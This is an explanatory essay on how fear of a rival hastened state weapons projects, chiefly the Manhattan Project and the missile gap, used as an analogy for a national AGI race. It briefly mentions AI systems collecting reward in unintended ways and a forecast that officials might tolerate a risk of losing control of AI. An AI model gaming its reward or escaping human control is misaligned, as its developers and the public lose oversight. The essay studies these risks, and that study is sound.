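# Fear of a rival's progress as a cause of haste in state weapons and AI projects

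## How can fear of a rival hurry a state project?

For most of the Second World War, the scientists and officials of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, believed they were racing Germany. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* recounts that Germany never came close to a usable weapon, but the Allies could confirm this only late in the war, when an intelligence mission called Alsos followed their armies into Europe. The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a state hurrying a dangerous project because it feared a rival that turned out to be far behind.

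The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. The leading AI systems come from companies that compete for customers and investors, and many people blame that competition for haste. If a government merged its country's AI companies into a single state-run or state-backed project, those commercial competitors would be gone, but fear of a foreign rival might put the same pressure on the project.

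Such a project would probably aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and perhaps at superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It is difficult because developers often train a system by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that either market competition or an arms race could lead programmers to loosen restraints.

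A single national project has no domestic competitor's launch to beat and no customers to lose, which seems to remove half of that worry. It could delay a system for six months of testing without losing anything at home, so there is reason to expect it to be more careful. But the Manhattan Project had no commercial competitors either, and its staff still thought they were in a race. That is why old weapons programmes are relevant here, although a project begun under the threat of Hitler is an imperfect guide to one run in peacetime.

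A perceived gap is how far ahead of or behind a rival a state believes it is, whether or not it is right. A lead is how far one side is actually ahead, usually measured in months or years. Haste means going faster than the project would have gone without the rival, and giving up some testing, safety or deliberation to do so.

### From evidence to a cost in safety

A rival's work can lead a state to skip a safety test through a series of steps, any of which can fail to happen. The state gets evidence about the rival, and analysts turn it into an estimate. Decision-makers come to believe the estimate, or something worse. They decide to hurry, and hurrying makes the project less safe. Anyone who blames a foreign rival for a domestic danger has to show that every step happened, and each step requires a different kind of proof.

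Evidence of a rival's progress should be judged by what analysts had at the time, which is often much less than historians have now. According to the Department of Energy, the Allies knew for most of the war that Germany had enough uranium for research and was strongly interested in Norwegian heavy water, a material for running a reactor. Beyond that, they had rumours. For AI, Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, suggests looking for top researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of computing power, and government spending, with espionage to fill the gaps. These signs mostly show effort, and it is harder to see from outside what that effort has achieved. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and even published measurements of its abilities are often inaccurate.

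A state's estimate of a rival's progress may go far beyond the evidence. Many of the physicists who had fled Europe thought that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) explains that, unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, they assumed that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry behind them. This assumption was defensible against Hitler, but a lack of news could never disprove it, because a secret crash programme and no programme at all look much the same from a distance. Researchers studying this link need dated, written estimates, preferably with the disagreements left in. For the Cold War, the best source is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question and records dissents.

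Leaders hurry a project in response to an estimate of a rival's progress only if someone with authority believes the estimate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis stressed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. He took this as a reason to study what decision-makers believe as well as what they face. Leaders also have reasons to profess fears they do not hold. Belfield notes that it remains unclear how far John F. Kennedy believed in the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet advantage in long-range missiles, and how far Kennedy simply found it useful against the Republicans. Rendall and colleagues suspect a similar mixture of belief and political convenience among Americans who warn of an AI race with China. Speeches are therefore weak evidence of belief. Private minutes are better evidence,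 as are actions that require sacrifices and win no public approval.

Two people can share a belief about a rival and still disagree about whether to hurry. Jervis gives the example of the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough that the country would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Advocates held that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Sometimes officials do not even consider the slower course. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither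 would.

If officials moved a deadline forward or sharply raised a budget soon after a new estimate of a rival's progress, and their papers gave the rival as the reason, that would be good evidence of a decision to hurry. Even then, the rival may not be the whole reason. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. But if Groves meant it, the disappearance of the German threat would not have changed his timetable.

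People most often assume that haste makes a project less safe. Rendall and colleagues think a race would leave the world less time to work on alignment and would draw money and people away from it. It would be premature to accept this reasoning without a supporting case, and they do not give one in which a state dropped a particular check because of a rival's progress. A convincing case would include a named test that managers cut short or a warning that they overruled, and a document connecting this to the schedule. It would also need a comparison with unhurried projects, since they have accidents too.

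### Four things that haste can mean

Fear of a rival can hurry a state project in several ways, which do not always occur together. The state may start the project earlier than it otherwise would, spend more on it, skip checks, or refuse to stop when the reason for hurrying has gone.

Estimates of how much earlier fear made a project start depend on guesses about what would have happened without it. Belfield thinks it plausible that the atomic scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile gap brought forward the build-up of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents, by around five years. The missile estimate is better supported, because the Soviets began their own build-up roughly five years later. Belfield also chose both episodes as cautionary tales, and said so when a reader objected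 that they could not establish how common such mistakes are.

Money is easier to measure. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Manhattan Project*, the programme employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American GDP. Belfield uses "sprint" to mean a crash project that takes a large share of national resources, around this level, for a few years. For an AGI project in 2022, the same share would have been about $84 billion a year. Spending is a poor measure of danger, though, because a well-funded project can test more and try several designs at once instead of relying on one.

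Skipped checks matter most for AI, because the feared accident may be one that nobody can recover from. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from a 2025 paper on AI strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This is a forecast of how officials would reason, and it assumes they accept that the risk is real. Officials who dismiss the risk would be even more willing to skip checks.

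A project started out of fear of a rival can continue after that fear has gone. Towards the end of 1944, when it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos. Many colleagues who, like him, had joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. If that is typical, correcting a mistaken estimate of a rival's progress halfway through a project may do much less good than correcting it before the project starts.

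Germany started early but did not sustain its effort. Its government set up a formal uranium research programme in April 1939, months before Franklin Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter warning of atomic weapons. According to the Department of Energy, the work then languished as researchers lost confidence that a bomb was feasible and the war diverted science and industry to more immediate needs.

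### Capability, intention and the security dilemma

A rival's capability, meaning what it could build, can differ from its intention, meaning what it is trying to build. Germany in 1940 had first-rate physicists, a strong industrial base and, after its conquests in the west, a supply of Belgian uranium and the world's largest heavy-water plant. American scientists inferred from these assets that Germany had a large bomb project. They had no need to wonder whether Hitler would want such a weapon, but they could not see whether the German leadership would fund one. According to Belfield, it decided against doing so in 1942.

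Analysts can also infer a rival's aims from its weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the research institute RAND, had worked for years on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack when a secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet ICBM force at four missiles. Ellsberg concluded that a government bent on world conquest would have built many more while it had the chance, so the low number cast doubt on the Soviets' supposed intention as well as their supposed capability. His argument depends on the Soviets having been able to build more, because a failed attempt would not be evidence of restraint.

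A reasonable but mistaken belief that a rival is ahead hurries a project just as much as a correct one. In October 1940 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments comparable to those of Enrico Fermi in New York. The Americans pulled far ahead from about 1941, but according to the Department of Energy they had no way of knowing it, and for years many of them believed Germany was ahead. Their fear had been reasonable at the start. Even Belfield, who regards the race as a mistake, allows that the scientists were arguably right to join it given what they knew.

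The haste may then alarm the rival. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another feel threatened and respond in kind. John Herz, who named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), described it as arising among groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own before the First World War, Britain saw a weapon aimed at itself. Such fears can be partly right, as Britain's was, which makes it hard for the states involved to judge a rival's intentions. Judging a rival too charitably is also dangerous. Jervis blames British policy in the 1930s partly on a readiness to treat Hitler as a man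 with limited grievances.

Scholars disagree about how much freedom a frightened state has to wait. Jervis thinks it varies, because a state that could survive being cheated or overtaken need not react to the first ambiguous sign. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, a national AI project would face foreign pressure more or less regardless of what the intelligence reports contained. On Jervis's view, the pressure would depend largely on how bad the people in charge of the project thought coming second would be, and some advocates of racing describe coming second in AI as permanent subjection.

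Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety, but that this is much harder beyond a state's borders. A government can order all its own AI companies to test more carefully without merging any of them, but it cannot order a foreign government to do the same. Merging the companies therefore removes competitive pressure that the state could already have controlled and leaves the pressure from foreign rivals in place.

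Supporters of racing reply that a country far enough ahead can slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. The idea is sound, but officials can use a lead for safety work only if they believe they have one. The Manhattan Project was ahead of Germany from about 1941, but nobody in charge of it knew this for most of the war.

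## What did fear of a German bomb do to the Manhattan Project?

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium atom. Physicists abroad read their results within weeks and realised that the process, nuclear fission, might release enough energy for a bomb. By May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and two colleagues in France had filed a patent on a uranium explosive. Germany therefore had no secret, but it had some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, and by September it was at war.

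### From the Einstein letter to a full-scale project

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He added that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein left Roosevelt to infer that Germany might be working towards a bomb. This was a fair inference, since the German government had begun to organise uranium research that April.

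Einstein's letter asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, some money for university laboratories, and attention to uranium supplies. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* overstates this by describing the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. Belfield notes that the United States then did very little until 1941.

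The reasoning that led to a crash programme came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum explaining how a bomb could work. It would need nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons. They badly underestimated how much uranium-235 was needed, but the physics was otherwise sound. They argued that Germany might already be developing the weapon, since all the relevant data were in print. No shelter would protect against it, they wrote, and the only effective reply would be a threat to respond in kind, so Britain should start at once even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Their argument required no evidence of a German project, only the possibility that German physicists had had the same idea.

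The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the proposal. In its report of July 1941, the committee judged that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to matter in the war. The one fact it had about Germany was that the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water. By then its members thought heavy water was useful mainly for reactors, which were unlikely to affect the war soon. Taken at face value, this was mildly reassuring, but they added that the Germans might have realised this too, and that the British approach would occur to any capable physicist.

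American scientists were slower to recognize this. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the main American review committee was still discussing slow-neutron bombs in May 1941, although Americans had known about the MAUD meetings. That summer the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant travelled from Britain to make the case in person. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

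Fear of Germany hardly changed between 1939 and 1941, but estimates of whether and how soon a bomb could be built did. While the weapon looked remote, the fear led to a committee and a small grant. It helped to produce a huge programme once the British had shown that a bomb looked practical.

The army took charge in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves became director that September. To save time, he funded several approaches at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee his contractors built three kinds of plant to separate uranium-235, and at Hanford in Washington they built reactors to make plutonium, a second possible bomb material. They started building before every component worked. The workforce building the largest Oak Ridge plant peaked in April 1944, but engineers had so much trouble making its metal membranes that they could not feed in the first uranium gas until January 1945. By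 Popp and colleagues' account, the uranium bomb took about two-thirds of the project's money and labour.

Groves worried that the Germans might use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to speed up production, which was reasonable given how Germany later built its rockets. American difficulties therefore gave him little comfort, even though the size of the American effort might have suggested that Germany, at war on several fronts, could not match it.

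### What Germany was doing

The German army's ordnance office took over uranium research in September 1939. Its scientists spent most of their effort on a reactor. In 1940 they chose heavy water over graphite to slow the neutrons, after careful measurements showed that the graphite available in Germany absorbed too many of them. They also tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, but gave that up in the autumn of 1941 and moved on to centrifuges, which never got beyond experiments. Until shortly before the end of the war, they had no working cyclotron, the machine American researchers had used to make the first tiny samples of plutonium.

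In early 1942, with the war in Russia going badly, the ordnance office needed weapons it could use soon. It handed the research to a civilian council, which continued it much as before. That June, after hearing from the physicists, the munitions minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was not worth pursuing. Belfield gives three reasons for the decision. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the labour and materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield attributes the decision to Hitler, but in Popp and colleagues' account the key official was Speer, who then put his resources into the V-2 rocket.

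The Manhattan Project was far larger than the German nuclear programme. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost around 500 times as much, or about 200 times as much after adjusting for Germany's smaller economy. The German programme employed dozens of scientists, while Los Alamos alone, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, had some 2,500 scientists, engineers and technicians at its peak. Germany could find large sums for weapons it believed in, such as the V-2, on which it spent 2 billion marks.

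| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime cost | about 10 million marks | about $2 billion |
| Reactor experiments, mid-1942 | 570 kg of uranium, 140 kg of heavy water | about 32,000 kg of graphite, with uranium |
| First self-sustaining reactor | none | December 1942 |
| Uranium metal | about 13,700 kg produced in the whole war | over 100,000 kg in a single reactor at Oak Ridge by late 1943 |

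Germany ran its last reactor experiment in the spring of 1945, in a cave in the small south-western town of Haigerloch. It used about 1,400 kg of heavy water and never sustained a chain reaction. An American research reactor of the same general type had started up a year earlier with about 6,300 kg, and even that reactor was far too weak to make plutonium efficiently.

Historians disagree about whether the German scientists were trying to build a bomb. Mark Walker, who studied about 400 of their secret reports, thinks the answer depends on what "trying" means. In his view, the Nazi state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists. They argue that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and that nobody in authority asked them to, which would mean that Germany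 never started a bomb project rather than abandoning one. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and it described something closer to a runaway reactor than a bomb.

Popp and colleagues compared German resources with what the American plants had required, and found that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944, but only if Germany had begun a large, well-coordinated project by about the middle of 1940 and almost everything had then gone right. They stress that this is the most favourable case they could construct. The timing matters for judging the Allied fear, because the danger that Germany would start in time was real in 1940 but had largely passed by the summer of 1942.

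The German scientists were not hurrying to beat the Americans. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) examines conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded while holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house in England. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg first suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the government. The transcripts are tricky evidence, because the men may have suspected hidden microphones and had reputations to protect. But Wellerstein found that both the transcripts and the Allied investigations consistently pointed to the same conclusion. The German scientists seem to have sincerely believed that their reactor research was well ahead of everyone else's, so they saw no reason to hurry. For much of the war, then, scientists on both sides thought Germany was ahead, and the Americans hurried because of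 that belief.

### How the Allies found out

American secrecy made the question harder to answer. Groves's rules prevented military intelligence officers from learning anything about atomic energy, so they would have had difficulty recognising signs of it in Germany. In the autumn of 1943, more than a year after Speer's decision, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested a separate intelligence unit under the Manhattan Project.

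The unit's code name was Alsos, Greek for "groves". General Groves was horrified, but kept the name because changing it would have attracted attention. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the first team had thirteen military personnel and six scientists, under Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, later became its scientific head. An office in London compiled files on up to fifty German nuclear scientists, including where they worked and lived. Alsos teams then travelled with or close behind the leading troops to seize papers and question scientists before anyone could destroy evidence or disappear.

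Their first results were encouraging but limited. In Italy, two physicists said they had done no atomic work for Germany and guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris, in August 1944, Joliot-Curie told the team that the Germans had made little progress. Some of his questioners did not entirely trust him because German scientists had worked in his laboratory during the occupation, but he gave them names.

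Clues from France and the Netherlands then led Goudsmit to the University of Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists and ordered equipment for nuclear research. American and French forces took the city in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, which he and a colleague read. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that he concluded that month that the Germans had not built a bomb and probably would not build one soon.

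This was much better evidence than anything Alsos had collected in Italy or Paris. Heisenberg and his correspondents had written to one another about their work without expecting the Allies to read it, and Heisenberg would have been central to any serious project. But the papers came from only one university. Germany had a second reactor group under Kurt Diebner, and nobody had yet found the roughly 1,200 tons of uranium ore that the German army had taken from Belgium in 1940.

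Writers give very different dates for when the Allies knew that Germany would not build a bomb. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, claims that Churchill's government knew for well over a year and let the Americans continue without telling them. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, dates the American discovery to 1944. Preston (2017) holds that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because an intelligence officer can think a German bomb very unlikely long before a general is willing to rule it out.

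Groves wanted the possibility of a German bomb ruled out. In April 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of the Belgian uranium ore near Stassfurt in central Germany. He wrote to Marshall that while the enemy still had this material, "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons. He thought that only capturing the ore would seem to remove the possibility for good. He wrote this five months after the Strasbourg findings and about two weeks before Germany surrendered. If only physical control of the ore would satisfy Groves, no intelligence estimate could have reassured him in time to change the schedule.

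Some signs of German interest did keep arriving. In February 1945 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told the White House that Germany had sent questions about American uranium research to an agent the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water and how they protected laboratory workers from neutrons. Wellerstein thinks that whoever wrote the questions was struggling to build a small reactor and had no idea that huge graphite reactors were already running at Hanford. An anxious official in Washington might have noticed only that Germany was still seeking information about uranium research.

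The news spread unevenly. An Allied intelligence committee had issued a report on Strasbourg's research, *The University of Strasbourg* (Roop, 1944), by 29 December 1944. Scientists at Los Alamos heard the news much later, according to the historian Martin Sherwin. However, one of them had heard something before the Strasbourg papers were found.

### Why the project did not slow down

Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos in January 1944 with the British team. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which Sherwin recorded in 1989, he recalled that his doubts began when he saw how much labour and industry the project needed. He found it hard to believe that Germany could do the same with less in the middle of a war. He said elsewhere that he stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Then, in October 1944, James Chadwick,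 the head of the British team, told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin was surprised that this was before Strasbourg and questioned the date, but Rotblat was certain of it because the conversation had made up his mind.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the security chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of the file was made up. The chief conceded that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that officials had threatened to deport Rotblat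 to keep him quiet, but Rotblat's own published account mentions only the accusation of spying and the demand for silence.

People often cite Rotblat's departure to show that the other scientists knew what he knew and stayed anyway, as one reader of *Are you really in a race?* did. That argument is only partly fair for late 1944. Rotblat had been a guest in the house of Chadwick, who saw intelligence that most scientists did not. Chadwick had once asked him to work out whether the Germans could shell London with radioactive material from strange structures on the French and Belgian coasts (Rotblat calculated that they could not). Most of Rotblat's colleagues had to rely on rumour and their own reasoning. But after Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, none of them could have been working to stop Hitler, and the project went faster.

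J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified that work on the bomb sped up after the war against Germany ended, because "we were still more frantic to have the job done." He did not think they had ever worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints this testimony, which he gave in answer to his own lawyer at the 1954 hearing that ended in the loss of his security clearance. He was defending his loyalty, so he had a reason to emphasise his zeal. But he gave a specific example. He had proposed design changes that would have made better use of the scarce bomb material, and Groves refused them because he would not accept any delay, though the two men disagreed about how long it would be.

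When the chairman of the same hearing asked Groves about the pace, however, Groves denied that it had accelerated. By his account, the urgency had been at its maximum all along. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had ordered him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone on the project who saw a delay coming had a duty to telephone Groves directly.

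Both men may have been right about their own part of the work. Groves had been pushing since 1942, and the scientists at Los Alamos may have felt the pressure most when the material for a bomb began to arrive. Neither man described any slackening after Strasbourg or after Germany's surrender. If Groves reported his orders accurately, there was no reason to expect one, because Stimson had told him to end the war and the war with Japan was still going on.

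Of the aims that replaced Germany, Japan is the best documented. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual change from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon as attention moved from Germany to Japan. He thinks this is why Szilárd appears to have changed his mind about the bomb, although it was the project's goals that had changed. Oppenheimer testified that people at Los Alamos had always assumed the military would use the bombs if it needed them. In June 1945 he sat on a panel of four scientists who advised the government on their use. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," he recalled, but they had heard that an invasion was inevitable and believed it.

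Diplomacy also set a deadline, because President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, in July. In his diary on 15 May, Stimson worried about playing for such high stakes without knowing whether the United States held its "master card", the bomb. Groves's team tested the first plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

It is harder to say how far the Soviet Union was a target from the beginning. The strongest evidence is Groves's dinner-table remark about subduing the Soviets, and Rotblat's two accounts of it differ. In 1985 he remembered Groves calling this the real purpose of the bomb, but in the 1989 interview he described it as only one purpose of the project. The second version is much less startling, because a general can have a future rival in mind while mainly trying to win the war.

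By 1945 the Soviet Union was affecting Groves's decisions. When Alsos entered Germany that February, it had taken on a second task of keeping German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands. In March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, in the planned Soviet zone. The bomb's political uses were still unsettled. According to Oppenheimer, Stimson and the scientists spent much of their discussion in June on whether the new weapon might help improve relations with the Soviets.

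The money already spent gave officials another reason to hurry. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project's cost was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. An official worried about that would want a working bomb before the war ended, whatever had happened to Heisenberg's reactor.

Some scientists did object late in the project, but to how the bomb might be used rather than to the pace of the work. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues, most of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, signed a petition to Truman. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless it had been told the detailed terms of surrender and still refused. They also warned that every city would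 be at risk if rival powers held such weapons without controls. The final version is dated 17 July, the day after the test. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

### Was the race a mistake?

Belfield argues that hurrying was an error. The United States and Britain thought they were in a desperate race, but no other country was racing, and Hitler never had a bomb that needed deterring. He concludes that the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The facts support his claim that Germany had no crash programme, but it is less clear that the people who decided to hurry were wrong to do so.

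One reader asked whether the two countries had been racing until 1942. Belfield replied that they had to some extent, but that funding is what counts, and by that measure it was never a sprint. The reactor experiments support both points. In the early summer of 1942, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Enrico Fermi's in Chicago each built an assembly that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. The groups were roughly level in physics, but Fermi was ahead in materials, with tonnes of graphite and uranium and far more about to arrive.

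The reader's objection is stronger than Belfield's answer allows, because of the order of events. When Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, the German army had not yet given up its uranium research and Speer had not yet made his decision. A perfectly informed spy in Berlin could have reported that German physicists had no design for a bomb, but not that Germany had decided against building one, since that decision came some months later.

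Another reader, Christian, objected that the argument relied on hindsight. He wrote that scepticism is not obviously the right response to so much uncertainty about the enemy, and that leaders should weigh the possible outcomes, which included a murderous regime with the only atomic bombs in the world. Belfield largely agreed, and called the American actions of 1939 to 1942 defensible. That seems right, because if coming second to Hitler would have been a catastrophe, even a small chance of it could justify a very large effort, and in 1940 and 1941 the chance was not negligible.

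This defence weakens over time, however, because it depends on uncertainty, and the Americans made little organised effort to reduce theirs until late 1943, when they were already building at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It also leaves out the risks of building a bomb, such as a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat had worked on the bomb for years with only Germany in mind, and he began to think about such a race only at Los Alamos in 1944, in conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The defence also cannot explain what happened after Strasbourg. One could reasonably have kept working at full speed through the winter of 1944 as insurance, but by May 1945 there was no German threat left. A third reader suggested that the tragedy was the decision to continue after that threat had gone, rather than Einstein's letter. That is a better account of the mistake, although anyone who thinks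 the bomb shortened the war with Japan will deny that continuing was a mistake.

### How much later would the bomb have come?

Belfield's counterfactual guess of perhaps a decade assumes that the United States would not have launched a crash programme during the war without the scientists' advocacy, and that no peacetime government would have spent as much. In support, Belfield points out that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all considered a bomb during the war, but none made a comparable effort.

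The comparison is weaker than it looks. Those countries were under bombardment, blockade or invasion, or soon would be, and none had nearly as much spare industry as the United States. Britain had also handed its research to the Americans, which reduced its need for a project of its own. More importantly, removing the fear of Germany would not necessarily have removed the scientists' advocacy. If Roosevelt had known in 1941 that Germany would never build a bomb, he would still have had the MAUD report, which promised a weapon in time for the war, and after Pearl Harbor he would have had an enemy to use it on. He might well have approved a smaller programme, or the same one.

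The answer also depends on when the fear disappears. Without the 1939 letter, the delay might have been slight, since little came of it before the British intervened. Good intelligence could have made the most difference in the summer of 1942. Groves did not begin acquiring land at Hanford or break ground for the first big separation plant at Oak Ridge until February 1943, so a government that knew about Speer's decision could have continued the research and postponed the factories at little cost. The bomb would then probably have come too late for the war and had to compete for money in peacetime, which could plausibly have delayed it by several years. Belfield speculates that if it had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, the prospects for international control would have been much better. That is possible, but only if the Soviet project, which relied heavily on American secrets,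 had been similarly delayed.

By November 1944 there was much less time to gain. One Hanford reactor had already started up, and the others followed in December and February. Even at full speed, Oak Ridge had only enough uranium-235 for one bomb by mid-August 1945. The supply of material limited the schedule as much as the work at Los Alamos did, so unless Groves had shut down the plants, a calmer pace would probably have delayed the first bombs by weeks or months. But American commanders were planning to invade Japan in November 1945, and a delay of that length might have left them without an atomic bomb before the invasion.

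## What was the missile gap, and what did the United States build because of it?

The missile gap was the mistaken belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs sooner and in far greater numbers than the Americans. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959, and the first Soviet one followed in January 1960. Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Soviets never had more ICBMs in place than the United States during the supposed gap.

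The CIA has released about 200 documents on this false alarm, including the National Intelligence Estimates and their dissents. The documents accompany Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication that also reprints a once-secret history by two agency analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

The perceived gap was mostly a difference between two forecasts. As the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains, Americans compared the ICBM force their government planned with the one analysts expected the Soviets to build. The greatest danger was therefore expected a year or more later, so the small number of Soviet missiles at the time did little to disprove it.

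### How the belief formed

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an ICBM. American analysts believed the claim and thought the missile, which they called the SS-6, had flown from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula on the Pacific. On 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

President Eisenhower had already asked a committee of outside experts how to improve warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians. The committee, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, went well beyond that question. In the secret Gaither Report of 7 November 1957, it warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on their bases, leaving the United States unable to strike back. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from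 80 to 600. Chalmers Roberts described the report on the front page of the *Washington Post* that December. The University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects the report to the missile-gap claims of the 1960 election.

The intelligence agencies were just as worried. On 12 November they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In a special estimate in December, they gave an earlier date, between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States was then planning to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the number 500. Analysts had previously predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, he writes, the Air Force applied the same number to missiles.

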